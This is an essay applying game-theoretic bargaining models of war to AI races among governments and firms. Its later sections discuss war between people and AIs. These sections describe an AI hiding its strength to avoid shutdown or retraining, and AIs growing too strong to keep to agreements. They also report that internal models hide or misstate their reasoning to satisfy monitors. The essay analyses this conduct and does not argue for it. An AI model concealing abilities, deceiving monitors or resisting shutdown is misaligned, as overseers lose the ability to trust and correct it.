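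If A thinks there is only a 25% chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth 63 to A on average, so A makes it. If B is in fact strong, B refuses and they fight. When A made the offer, A put its chance of winning at 60% and B put its own at 70%, which adds up to 130%. Both sides were optimistic even though neither had reasoned badly.

In this model, fights can happen even when the estimates add up to less than 125%. If A considers B equally likely to be strong or weak, A expects 40 from a contest. A split that gave A between 40 and 44 would therefore be better for A than a contest, and even a strong B would accept it. But the low offer is worth 50 to A on average, so A still risks a fight.

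Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this kind of example. Once B refuses, A knows that B is strong and would rather offer 56 than fight, so A would make that offer if the two sides could still talk. On this view, the war happens because the model doesn't allow a second offer, and by then only B is optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if B's strength could take three or more values, A might still be optimistic after a refusal. They also show that if A can always prevent war by reopening talks, a side that is content with the present arrangement never has to concede anything, because the other side can't carry out its threat.

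In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay argued that mutual optimism doesn't explain war even when either side can start one alone, because war can occur without mutual optimism and mutual optimism without war. Their *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) gives an example in which two countries know of a new weapon. Each country is equally likely to have the weapon, a defense against it, or neither, and doesn't know which is true of the other. A country with the weapon wins 90% of wars against a country with neither, but only 30% against one with a defense. In any other war, the two sides are equally likely to win. The countries now hold equal shares, and war would do each of them a little damage.

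A country with a defense has a 57% chance of winning against an average opponent, so when two such countries face each other, both expect to win. They still stay at peace, because a defense helps only against a country with the weapon, and that country will attack anyway. The defender's choice to start a war therefore matters only against other opponents, where its chance of winning is 50%, too low to justify the cost of war. Countries with the weapon do attack countries that have neither the weapon nor a defense, but those countries never expected to win.

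Both pairs of authors accept that hidden information can lead rational states to war, so much of this dispute is about what to call such a war. For AI, the common prior matters more than the name, and it is a strong assumption to make about a technology with no precedent. Two experts can study the same evidence on how quickly AI will improve and still disagree because they started with different ideas about what intelligence requires. Fearon would count this as a limit on their rationality, though he finds such disagreements entirely plausible. If AI developers disagree for this reason, sharing everything they know may not bring their estimates together.

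### Who is ahead in AI?

There is little direct evidence about whether rivals in AI each expect to win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that the United States is "leading China, and all others" and will continue to do so. But a president has reasons to sound confident whatever he believes, and a current lead doesn't imply any particular chance of winning. They also mention a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Its members might have been confident of winning or afraid of losing. Comparable public estimates from China's leaders, or from the companies racing each other, are hard to find.

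Historians have a similar problem with past wars. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* notes that scholars often infer how optimistic the two sides were only after the fighting has started, and struggle to check those inferences. The war of 1904 is a better case than most because Japan's chief of staff gave a numerical estimate of Japan's chances beforehand.

Rendall and colleagues think two states could go to war over AI with both expecting to win, partly because AI is hard to measure. A government can count an enemy's planes, missiles, chips and data centers, but the same chips can produce much better or worse AI systems depending on training methods that companies keep secret. Tests of what these systems can do are imprecise and often misleading. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. In a crisis, officials might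 have to judge all this quickly while sorting through huge amounts of AI-generated data, some of it intended to deceive them.

Even if A and B could measure their present strength perfectly, both could still expect to win, because the result also depends on how their strength changes. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could become an overwhelming one. Some analysts think instead that espionage would soon wipe out any lead. So if A is ahead today, A could expect to win because it leads, and B because it plans to copy whatever A builds.

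The sides may also mean different things by winning. If A means building the first superintelligence and B means having AI in the most factories, both could be right to expect to win. Their estimates of their own chances could add up to 160% without any disagreement, and they might fairly easily reach a deal that gave each what it cared about.

### Deals that depend on who is right

Rivals with a real disagreement can sometimes use it to reach a deal. Suppose A and B choose a public milestone, such as the first AI to pass a set of tests run by a neutral body. Whoever reaches it first gets 90 and the other gets 10. If each is 80% confident of getting there first, each values the deal at

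0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74

The contest is worth only 64 to each of them, so both prefer the deal, although no fixed split would have satisfied them.

The deal is better for both sides, whatever the true odds, if the side that reaches the milestone first is also the side that would have won the contest. The contest would leave the winner with 80 and the loser with nothing, while the deal would leave them with 90 and 10. If A is right that B has only a 20% chance of winning, B still gets 26 on average from the deal, compared with 16 from the contest. Rivals can therefore agree to this deal even if they can't agree on the odds for a lottery, where each would insist on at least a 64% chance of the whole prize.

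DiGiovanni's idea that two AIs could simulate a war and honor the result is the same type of deal. Each of these rivals would value it at 80 if both trusted the simulation.

The choice of milestone can determine whether a side accepts the deal. Suppose A is behind in research but has the stronger army. It thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a fight but only a 50% chance of reaching the milestone first. The deal is then worth 50 to A, so A would rather fight.

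A milestone can also encourage the rush that the parties wanted to avoid. Under a 90/10 split, coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, and by Tullock's formula two equal rivals would each spend 20 competing for that difference. A 75/25 split cuts the difference to 50, but each side then values the deal at 65, barely more than the contest. The parties could instead bet on something that neither controls, such as whether outside researchers will find one approach to building AI more promising than another by a certain date. This works only if the parties also disagree strongly about that question.

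A cautious party might also ask why its rival wants the bet. Fey and Ramsay's theorem is closely related to results in economics about trade in risky assets. If two rational people share a common prior, they can't both know that each expects to profit from such a trade, because each should suspect that the other knows something. A milestone deal is less suspicious because both sides also have an ordinary reason to want it: it saves the 20 that a contest would destroy. If they talk and conclude that their chances are equal, each still values the deal at 50 and the contest at 40. But they could then split the prize evenly and have nothing to race for. Milestone deals are therefore most useful for disagreements that persist after both sides have heard each other out.

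The loser also has to accept its 10. If its chance of winning a fight is still above 12.5%, it would do better to fight, unless something can hold it to the agreement.

### A shared AI that settles the bets

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows how two parties could build such bets into an AI that they own together. Critch proves that when the parties disagree about facts, both can end up worse off than they need to be if they negotiate a fixed weight for each side's utility and have the AI maximize the weighted total. Harsanyi recommended a formula like this for combining people's preferences.

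In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects a utility of 27 (0.9 × 30), compared with 20 from an even split.

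A robot with fixed weights can't do this, because the color it sees doesn't change how much weight it gives Alice and Bob. If Alice's weight is below one third, it gives Bob the cake. If her weight is above two thirds, it gives Alice the cake, and in between it cuts the cake in half.

Critch's theorem gives the rule that the AI has to follow if no other policy would be better for both parties. At each step, it chooses the action that maximizes

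wA × PA × EA + wB × PB × EB

wA is the weight the parties gave A at the start, and PA is the probability A's beliefs assigned to everything the AI has observed so far, given what the AI did. EA is the utility A would now expect from the action under its own beliefs. B's terms are defined the same way. A party's influence therefore grows when the AI observes what that party predicted. If the parties have the same beliefs, PA and PB are always equal, so the weights never shift and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

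If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, one red image shifts them to 9 to 1 in Alice's favor, and a second observation that favored her as strongly would make it 81 to 1. Small disagreements also compound. If Alice gives each of ten events a 60% chance, Bob gives each 40%, and all ten happen, her weight becomes about 58 times his. Overconfidence is especially damaging under this rule. If a party gives an event a 1% chance, its rival gives it 50%, and the event happens, the party's weight relative to its rival's falls by a factor of 50.

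The parties can agree to the rule without thinking that good forecasters deserve more, because each expects its own predictions to come true. If A thinks AI progress will speed up and B thinks it will stall, A can accept less influence if progress stalls, since A doubts it will, in exchange for more if it speeds up. B can make the opposite trade. Under any policy that left out such a trade, both would still want to make one.

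The amount that changes hands depends on the parties' utility functions. If Alice's weight were nine times Bob's and both had logarithmic utility, the AI would give her 90% of the resources and him 10%. If both had linear utility, it would give her everything, even if her weight were only slightly larger than his. Parties with linear utility would in effect be betting everything on their forecasts.

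They might also be betting on forecasts that have little to do with their dispute. The rule counts everything the AI observes, so a party could gain control of the future by predicting the weather better, even if it is neither kind nor wise.

Critch's proof assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Aumann showed that rational people with a common prior can't do this, so the result suits parties who started from different priors. If Bob is confident because he has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn from him before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for his information.

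The rule also doesn't set the starting weights. An AI that served only A from the beginning would satisfy it, since any change that helped B would hurt A. Two rivals who each expect 64 from a contest would need starting weights under which each expects more than 64, and Critch leaves finding such weights to later work. Even with good starting weights, the party whose predictions fail will later wish it had never agreed, so something has to stop it from taking back control.

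Critch thinks getting honest answers from the parties is even harder. Alice could exaggerate what she would get without a deal so that Bob offers her a larger starting weight. She might also misreport her beliefs to make the AI's decisions seem to affect her more than they do.

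## Hidden strength and the incentive to bluff

Alice's reasons for exaggerating in Critch's example apply to almost any negotiation. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each gets better terms if the other overestimates that strength. As a result, two sides can end up fighting even though both know some deal would be better.

### One offer to an unknown rival

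Slantchev and Tarar's model shows how this happens. A makes a single offer, and only B knows whether it is strong or weak. Suppose a strong B has a 60% chance of winning, a weak B has a 30% chance, and a contest would destroy 20% of a prize of 100. A strong B will accept no less than 48 and a weak B no less than 24, so A's two sensible offers are 48 and 24.

| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
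|---|---|---|
| 48 | A keeps 52 | A keeps 52 |
| 24 | A keeps 76 | They fight, and A expects 32 |

The low offer gains A 24 if B is weak and loses A 20 if B is strong. If A thinks B is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth 76 − 44q on average. This is more than the 52 A would otherwise get if q is below 24/44, so A risks the low offer unless it thinks the chance that B is strong is about 55% or higher.

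If A thinks the two kinds of B are equally likely, the low offer is worth 54 to A, only 2 more than the safe one. For those 2 points, A accepts a 50% chance of a fight. On average, the low offer destroys 10 points and leaves B 12 worse off than the safe offer would, but A has no reason to count B's losses. A takes this risk even though an even split would be better than fighting for A and for either kind of B.

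A has less reason to gamble on a low offer when a contest would destroy more of the prize. If a contest would destroy 5% of the prize, A makes the low offer whenever it thinks B has less than an 85% chance of being strong. If it would destroy half, that cutoff falls to 23%. Risk aversion also makes A more careful. With square-root utility and the usual loss of 20%, A makes the low offer only when it thinks the chance that B is strong is below about 29%.

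If B knows that A will try to avoid a fight by raising a refused offer of 24 to 48, even a weak B will refuse 24. Unless refusing risks a fight, a refusal doesn't show that B is strong.

A can also be unsure how willing B is to fight. Even if both agree on who would probably win, A may not know how much B minds the losses. In Fearon's version, A seizes part of what is in dispute and B decides whether to fight to get it back. The more A takes, the greater the risk of war, and A will usually accept some risk unless its own losses from war would be large. In many accounts of the Korean War, for example, North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend the South, and the United States then misjudged whether China would defend the North. In a contest over AI, a government might know roughly how many chips its rival has but have little idea how much that rival fears a disaster.

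### Why B can't just tell the truth

If a strong B announced that it was strong, A would learn nothing, because a weak B would say the same. Being believed would raise A's offer to the weak B from 24 to 48. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making them. Fearon proves that in his model, setting aside cases where A chooses its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet. Talk can matter more when the same parties meet often enough to build a reputation for honesty.

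To be believed, B has to do something that a weak B would not want to copy. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who backed down.

Spending money may not be enough to prove B's strength. Suppose that once A is sure how strong B is, the two sides split the savings from peace equally, so that a strong B gets 58 and a weak B gets 34. A strong B will pay at most 10 to be believed, because it can always expect 48 from fighting. A weak B would pay up to 24 to pass for strong. If the signal costs both the same, a weak B would pay any price that a strong B would.

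The risk of a contest works better because a weak B has more to fear from one. Suppose B can stage a confrontation that might turn into a contest. If no contest follows, A will believe that B is strong and give it 58. A weak B will avoid the confrontation only if the chance of a contest is above about 71%. A strong B will accept even that risk, since it still expects about 51 from the confrontation.

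Such a signal can cause fights that would not otherwise happen. If A thinks B has a 60% chance of being strong and gets no signal, A's best single offer is 48, which B accepts whether strong or weak. If a strong B can stage the confrontation first, A and B fight about 42% of the time.

Sometimes one side fights in order to send a signal. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek a war to prove that it is stronger than others think. A small nation may fight a war it expects to lose, as the Finns and the Chechens did, to show that it would be hard to rule.

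### July 1914

The weeks before the First World War show how hard it can be to believe a true warning. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On July 18 Germany's secretary of state, Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because the Germans knew that Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight.

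Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had secrets too. He knew that if the extent of German support for Austria came out, Germany would look like the aggressor, which could lose him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn the British public against Germany. He therefore avoided asking directly what Britain would do in a war, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a peace conference. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary, Grey, did not see the need for a stronger warning until July 29, by which time it was much harder for Austria or Germany to back down.

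In 1914, mobilizing an army was a more believable signal than a diplomatic note, but it also brought war closer. Leaders thought whoever struck first would have a large advantage, so only a few such steps were enough to commit both sides to war. If they had believed that defenders had the advantage, they might have been able to show their resolve without destroying the chance of a deal.

The case is not a clean test because an important school of historians argues that German leaders wanted the war. If they did, misread warnings explain less of what happened, although the chancellor's efforts to hide his intentions would still fit the theory.

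### Could a better procedure prevent every fight?

A and B might avoid some fights by bargaining differently, for example by exchanging several offers or sending sealed proposals to a mediator. But for ordinary sales, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can remove the problem completely. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know only their own value for an item, and either of them might value it more. If they bargain voluntarily and nobody outside adds money, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more. Each side has a reason to misstate its value to get a better price, so some worthwhile sales fall through. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, even the best procedure leads to a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does.

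The theorem does not apply directly to contests, because both sides know that peace would save something. In the standard model of a sale, that knowledge makes it possible to design a procedure that always produces a deal. But what each side expects from a contest also depends on the other side's secret strength, which can rule out such a procedure. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that if peace would save little and each side is unsure how strong the other is, every procedure that lets either side reject an agreement leaves some chance of war. Helmut Bester and Karl Wärneryd had reached a similar result in 2006.

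Suppose A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. Two sides of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time. A strong side therefore has a 65% chance of beating an opponent of unknown strength. If a contest destroys 20% of a prize worth 100, a strong side can expect 65% of the remaining 80, or 52, from fighting.

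A procedure that always ends in peace must give a weak side as much on average as a strong one, because a weak side can say and do whatever a strong side would, and would pretend to be strong if that got it more. A must get at least 52 on average, whether it is strong or weak, and so must B. That adds up to 104, which is more than the whole prize. If a contest destroyed more than about 23% of the prize, even two strong sides would prefer an equal split to fighting. Fey and Ramsay also consider subsidies from outsiders. In this example, a third party could cover the shortfall by adding 4 to the prize in return for peace.

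Uncertainty about the costs of fighting is easier to deal with. If both sides know that B would win 60% of the time, a 60–40 split in B's favor is better for both than a contest, however small their private costs are. A procedure that always imposed this split would always keep the peace. Fey and Ramsay show that under any fully peaceful procedure, what a side privately knows about its costs can't affect how well it does. Real negotiators who think they can get more than 60% may not agree to be bound by such a procedure.

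For AI developers, hidden strength is a bigger obstacle to compromise than hidden fears. Two governments could still agree on a division that reflects their known strengths even if neither knows how much the other fears a disaster. But if neither knows how good the other's best AI is, there may be no procedure that is sure to work.

### What AI developers can hide

The best evidence that AI companies have hidden strength comes from their own staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, rivals could learn less and less about their strength from the products on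 sale.

Outsiders have seen some evidence of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These results are unusually good signals because other mathematicians can check them, a company with only weak models could not easily have produced them, and publishing a proof doesn't give away the model that found it. But they are evidence only about mathematics, and a rival trying to predict a contest would also need to know about cyberattacks, the speed of internal research, and how many copies of the model the company could run.

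A company could lose its lead by offering other kinds of proof. Suppose B is strong only because it has found a better way to train AI systems. If B proves this by explaining the method, A can use it too. If B could prove its strength and keep the method secret, it would get 58 from a deal that splits the savings from peace equally. But if A copies the method and B's chance of winning drops from 60% to 40%, B expects only 32 from a contest and gets 42 from a deal. B would do better to say nothing and fight, which would give it an expected 48. Under these assumptions, B should disclose the method only if it would still have more than a 47.5% chance of winning afterwards.

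A general can parade missiles past foreign diplomats without teaching anyone to build them. Revealing a training method is riskier because it may fit on a few pages, and a rival with enough chips could put it to use quickly.

Companies sometimes reveal their progress anyway. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several reasons, including showing strength and commitment, scaring cautious competitors out of the race, and preventing others from patenting the same idea. In the paper's model, firms can hide a breakthrough, and rivals may benefit from one only if it comes soon after the competition begins.

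Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to some maximum, while safety research advances more slowly. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm sees its rival's models only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys them.

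Suppose a firm that does safety research advances at half the maximum speed, and models stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly races will be three months of full-speed work ahead before its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't undo the lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't keep to a safe pace, however short the delay before models are revealed. When the risk is moderate, they can if the delay is short enough, and when it is high enough, they can even if the delay is long. Both firms can therefore gain by agreeing to reveal internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators.

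In this model, the systems that give a firm hidden strength are harmless until the firm deploys them. That is optimistic, since Mills reports that unreleased AI systems have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### When openness makes a race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, more knowledge sometimes made disaster more likely, so rivals should not necessarily reveal as much as they can. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends that model by adding luck, so a team that is behind can still win.

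The importance of luck depends on a number they call decisiveness, or m. If state 1 has performance k₁ and state 2 has performance k₂, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6. A higher m usually makes it more tempting to sacrifice safety for a small gain in performance.

Learning a rival's strength can make states more careful or less careful. States that find they are far apart in strength can take precautions, because the leader is fairly secure and the laggard has little hope of catching up. States that find they are close may both abandon precautions to get ahead. If each knows only its own strength, much of the danger comes from weak states that skip precautions in the hope that their rival is weak too. In a simulation with very hostile states, openness is safer than secrecy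 when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. States that don't know their own strength are always at least as safe as those that do, because neither can tell whether taking risks would help.

One example Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate this is a bluff that went wrong. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would believe they were far behind and give way. The US Air Force did believe the Soviet Union was ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

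Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented the race. But the American arsenal grew from 40 to more than 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, after the mistake had come to light, so false beliefs may explain why the buildup began but can't explain most of it. The episode is better evidence that bluffing is dangerous. In the one-offer example, a weak B that passes for strong gets more, but a real rival may decide to catch up instead of conceding more.

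The space race illustrates how openness can spur a close rival. The United States gave its satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Four months later, the United States launched its own satellite. South Africa, by contrast, assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, largely because it kept them secret. These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but a few selected cases can't show how often each one operates.

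Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is most useful early in a race, when nobody is sure which research will pay off, and that secrecy may be safer near the end. They leave out negotiation, and acknowledge that information would play a different role if the states could make agreements. Suppose both sides in the earlier example, where each might be strong or weak, turn out to be strong and both learn this. They are then equal rivals, with the usual range of 40 to 60. But if they still fail to agree, they know they are closely matched, which is when rivals in a decisive race have the most reason to cut corners. Rivals should therefore exchange information about their strength as part of serious talks, preferably well before the end of the race.

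### When an AI is one of the parties

So far, both sides have been human. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AIs that have roughly human-level power, can plan strategically, and have goals at odds with people's. Goldstein argues that information failures and commitment problems would both be especially likely in such a conflict.

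Many of the arguments about information concern how hard it would be to predict the winner. Tests of AI ability don't show how likely an AI would be to win a war against people. No such war has ever happened, and one might be fought mainly over data and computer networks. People can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings, and AIs can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

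But uncertainty that both sides share does not cause fights. Suppose B in the one-offer example doesn't know its own strength either, and both sides think B is equally likely to be strong or weak. B then expects a 45% chance of winning, worth 36, so A offers 36 and B accepts. An AI that has never fought a war might know little more than its developers do about how well it would fight.

Goldstein recognizes this and gives three reasons why people and AIs would also disagree. They may analyze the same evidence differently. People may be overconfident, because many doubt that AIs could ever be more than obedient tools. And each side may bluff, which could work unusually well when so little is known about AI abilities.

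Overconfidence is the most convincing of these. People who think an AI has no chance of winning will see no reason to offer it anything, but even a weak B with a 30% chance of winning expects 24 from fighting. The argument about bluffing is less clear. An AI that exaggerated its power might alarm people into shutting it down or retraining it, so it would often do better to hide its strength, as South Africa did. People would then offer too little and find out too late that the AI was strong. This is as dangerous as a bluff, but the remedy is different because people would need to discover abilities the AI was hiding.

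People also have advantages over AIs that no state has over its enemies. Developers can run many copies of a model in simulated crises and watch what the copies do. Developers also choose the model's training data and can examine its internal workings, even if they understand them poorly. These advantages depend on how reliable the tests are. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, the models may already have some private information, and developers could lose much of their advantage as the models improve.

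Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes stop at what the conflict theorist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory, so the two sides would have fewer such limits to agree on. That would make a war more destructive, but if both sides foresaw this, they would have more to gain from a deal and less reason to gamble on a low offer. Goldstein doesn't weigh this effect against the other risks or estimate how likely a war would be overall.

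The case for commitment problems is stronger because they can arise even when each side knows the other's strength exactly. AIs are likely to become more powerful with more computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may help to improve themselves. People might reasonably doubt that an AI would keep to today's terms once it was much stronger. Some of the most likely disputes are also about power itself. An AI that agrees to let people switch it off will be weaker the next time they bargain, and one that people allow to improve itself will be stronger.

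## When a shift in power makes promises hard to believe

Rivals can fail to agree even when neither has anything to hide. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. Powell points out that by the time Britain went to war in 1939, it had become more certain of his aims and had decided it would rather fight than accept them. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Hidden strength is also a poor explanation for such long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. The two sides may go on fighting because neither trusts the other to keep a deal once the balance of power changes.

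### Why B would fight now

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a contest that would destroy 20% of a prize of 100. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer an even split. But A is getting stronger, and both know that it will soon have an 80% chance of winning. A could then expect 64 from fighting and would accept nothing less, which would leave B with at most 36. B expects 40 from fighting today, so it attacks, although both sides would do better with an even split that lasted.

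To prevent this, A could promise to keep to the even split after it has grown stronger, and if B believed the promise, it would have no reason to attack. But A will later be able to get 64 instead of 50 by breaking its word, and no court or police force will stop it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would be better for everyone fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. B's move is a preventive attack, which a side makes now because it expects to be weaker later.

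Fearon stresses that B can fear the peace it will have to accept later without expecting A to attack it. In Fearon's account, the United States went to war over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from gaining so much control over oil that it could dictate terms to countries that depended on it. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade America. Less competition among oil sellers would have meant higher prices, whatever Saddam Hussein intended.

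This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. A and B agree about who would win today and who would win tomorrow, so sharing more information would not help. B would have less reason to attack if it were less sure that A would grow stronger.

### How large a shift is too large

Powell works out how far power has to shift before no promise can prevent a fight. In each period of the general version, A and B divide a benefit worth 1, such as a year's income from a territory. Each values the next period's benefit at δ times this period's, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for patient parties, so the whole stream is worth V = 1/(1 − δ). MA(t) is what A can expect to secure by fighting in period t, and MB(t) is the same for B.

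To keep B from attacking in period t, A has to offer it at least MB(t). A can hand over everything in the current period, which is worth 1. For the periods after that, B will believe only an offer that leaves A as much as A could then get by fighting, so A can promise no more than V − MA(t + 1). The most that A can offer is therefore

1 + δ[V − MA(t + 1)]

and B fights if MB(t) is greater than this. Since 1 + δV is equal to V, rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition for a fight:

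δMA(t + 1) − MA(t) > V − [MA(t) + MB(t)]

The left side is how much A's prospects in a fight improve from one period to the next. The right side is the losses the two parties would avoid by staying at peace. They fight when the shift in power is larger than those losses.

The condition becomes much simpler if a contest destroys a fraction d of the prize, A's chance of winning rises once by Δ and then stays the same, and both sides are very patient. They then fight if

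Δ(1 − d) > d

or, put another way, if Δ is greater than d/(1 − d). The middle column of the table gives this threshold.

| Share of the prize destroyed | Shift that makes a fight certain | Shift that is enough if the two would later split the savings equally |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Above 5 points | Above 3 points |
| 10% | Above 11 points | Above 6 points |
| 20% | Above 25 points | Above 12.5 points |
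| 50% | Above 100 points (impossible) | Above 50 points |

Powell's threshold assumes that B will keep everything the two sides save by not fighting, which is the most hopeful assumption about later bargaining. That is why B could hope for as much as 36 in the example where A's chance rises to 80%. If they split the savings equally, B would get only 26, and a shift half as large would be enough to make it attack.

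Fearon's model is less hopeful still, because A makes the demands in every period and can keep all the savings. B attacks if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

where p1 is A's chance of winning now, p2 is its chance from the next period on, and cB is what a war would cost B. If δ is 0.9, the whole stream of benefits is worth ten periods' income. Suppose a war would cost B two periods' income. B will then attack if it expects A's chance of winning to rise from 50% to more than about 58%.

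A can sometimes avoid a contest by giving B more before the shift. If A's chance is about to rise from 50% to 80% and a contest would destroy 20% of the prize, A could give B everything the two sides receive while B is still strong. This is enough if at least a sixteenth of the prize's total value arrives before the shift. A country that grows slowly over decades has plenty of time to make such transfers. A developer of advanced AI would find this harder if nearly all the value came after the breakthrough, because it would have little to give B before then.

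These calculations assume that a later fight would be as destructive as an early one. But a decisive strategic advantage could let A win with hardly any damage. If A could soon take the whole prize without loss, B could expect nothing from waiting. B would attack even if that destroyed half the prize, because an even chance of winning the other half is worth 25. The conditions in the last row of the table would not prevent an attack in this case.

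### Striking first and giving ground

A related problem arises when whoever attacks first has an advantage. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Trading partners often stay honest because a cheated partner can retaliate next time, but the gunslingers don't face that threat because the victim would be dead.

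Let pF be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and pS its chance if B does. A will keep to a deal that gives it a share x only if x is greater than pF − cA, where cA is A's cost of fighting. B will keep to it only if x is less than pS + cB. No deal is safe from both of them if

pF − pS > cA + cB

When fighting destroys a fraction of the prize, the gap between pF and pS replaces Δ in Powell's simple condition, and the thresholds in the middle column of the table apply again. Suppose a contest would destroy 20% of the prize and each rival would win 65% of the time by striking first, so the gap is 30 points. Each expects 52% of the prize from a surprise attack, so no split satisfies both. If each would win only 60% of the time by striking first, each would expect 48%, and they could settle on a split that gives each between 48% and 52%.

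Powell treats first-strike advantages and shifts in power as the same problem, because a side that chooses to negotiate shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Cyberattacks on AI projects might create similar pressure to strike first, since an attacker who has found a weakness in a rival's systems can use it only until the rival repairs it.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they did not conclude that one side would always have to attack, and they had been at peace while holding the same weapons. More often, a first-strike advantage reduces the number of deals that both sides would keep, which makes hidden information or other obstacles more likely to lead to war.

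A deal can also shift power itself. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. But Fearon later found that a side can make a series of small concessions without war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. Powell calculates that when fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, a single concession makes war certain only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as before.

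This makes some concessions over AI safer than others. A government can let a rival buy advanced chips a few thousand at a time and stop if the rival breaks its promises. But once a rival has a copy of a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), nobody can take that copy back.

Peace can fail even when power isn't shifting, if it costs too much to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose two equal rivals split a prize of 100 evenly, but each has to spend 15 on deterring the other, so each keeps 35. A contest that destroyed 20% of the prize would leave the winner with 80 and no rival to deter. An even chance of winning that is worth 40 to each side, which is more than they get from peace. An agreement over AI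 could fail for this reason if it left both sides racing at full speed to keep up with each other.

### How often does this happen?

Historians have found this motive in many wars. A. J. P. Taylor even said that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of the Russian army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a war while it was still relatively weak. But such a promise would have been so hard to enforce that Fearon thinks it was not worth proposing.

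Fearon does not claim that this alone produced the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way. Their fear of the future made them more willing to risk a war that other causes then helped bring about. A list of wars is also a biased sample, because it leaves out the times when power shifted and nobody attacked. Eisenhower, for example, considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear force, but rejected the idea.

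Laboratory experiments avoid that bias because the researcher decides who will face a shift in power. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, sought to separate the effect of the commitment problem from that of private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference.

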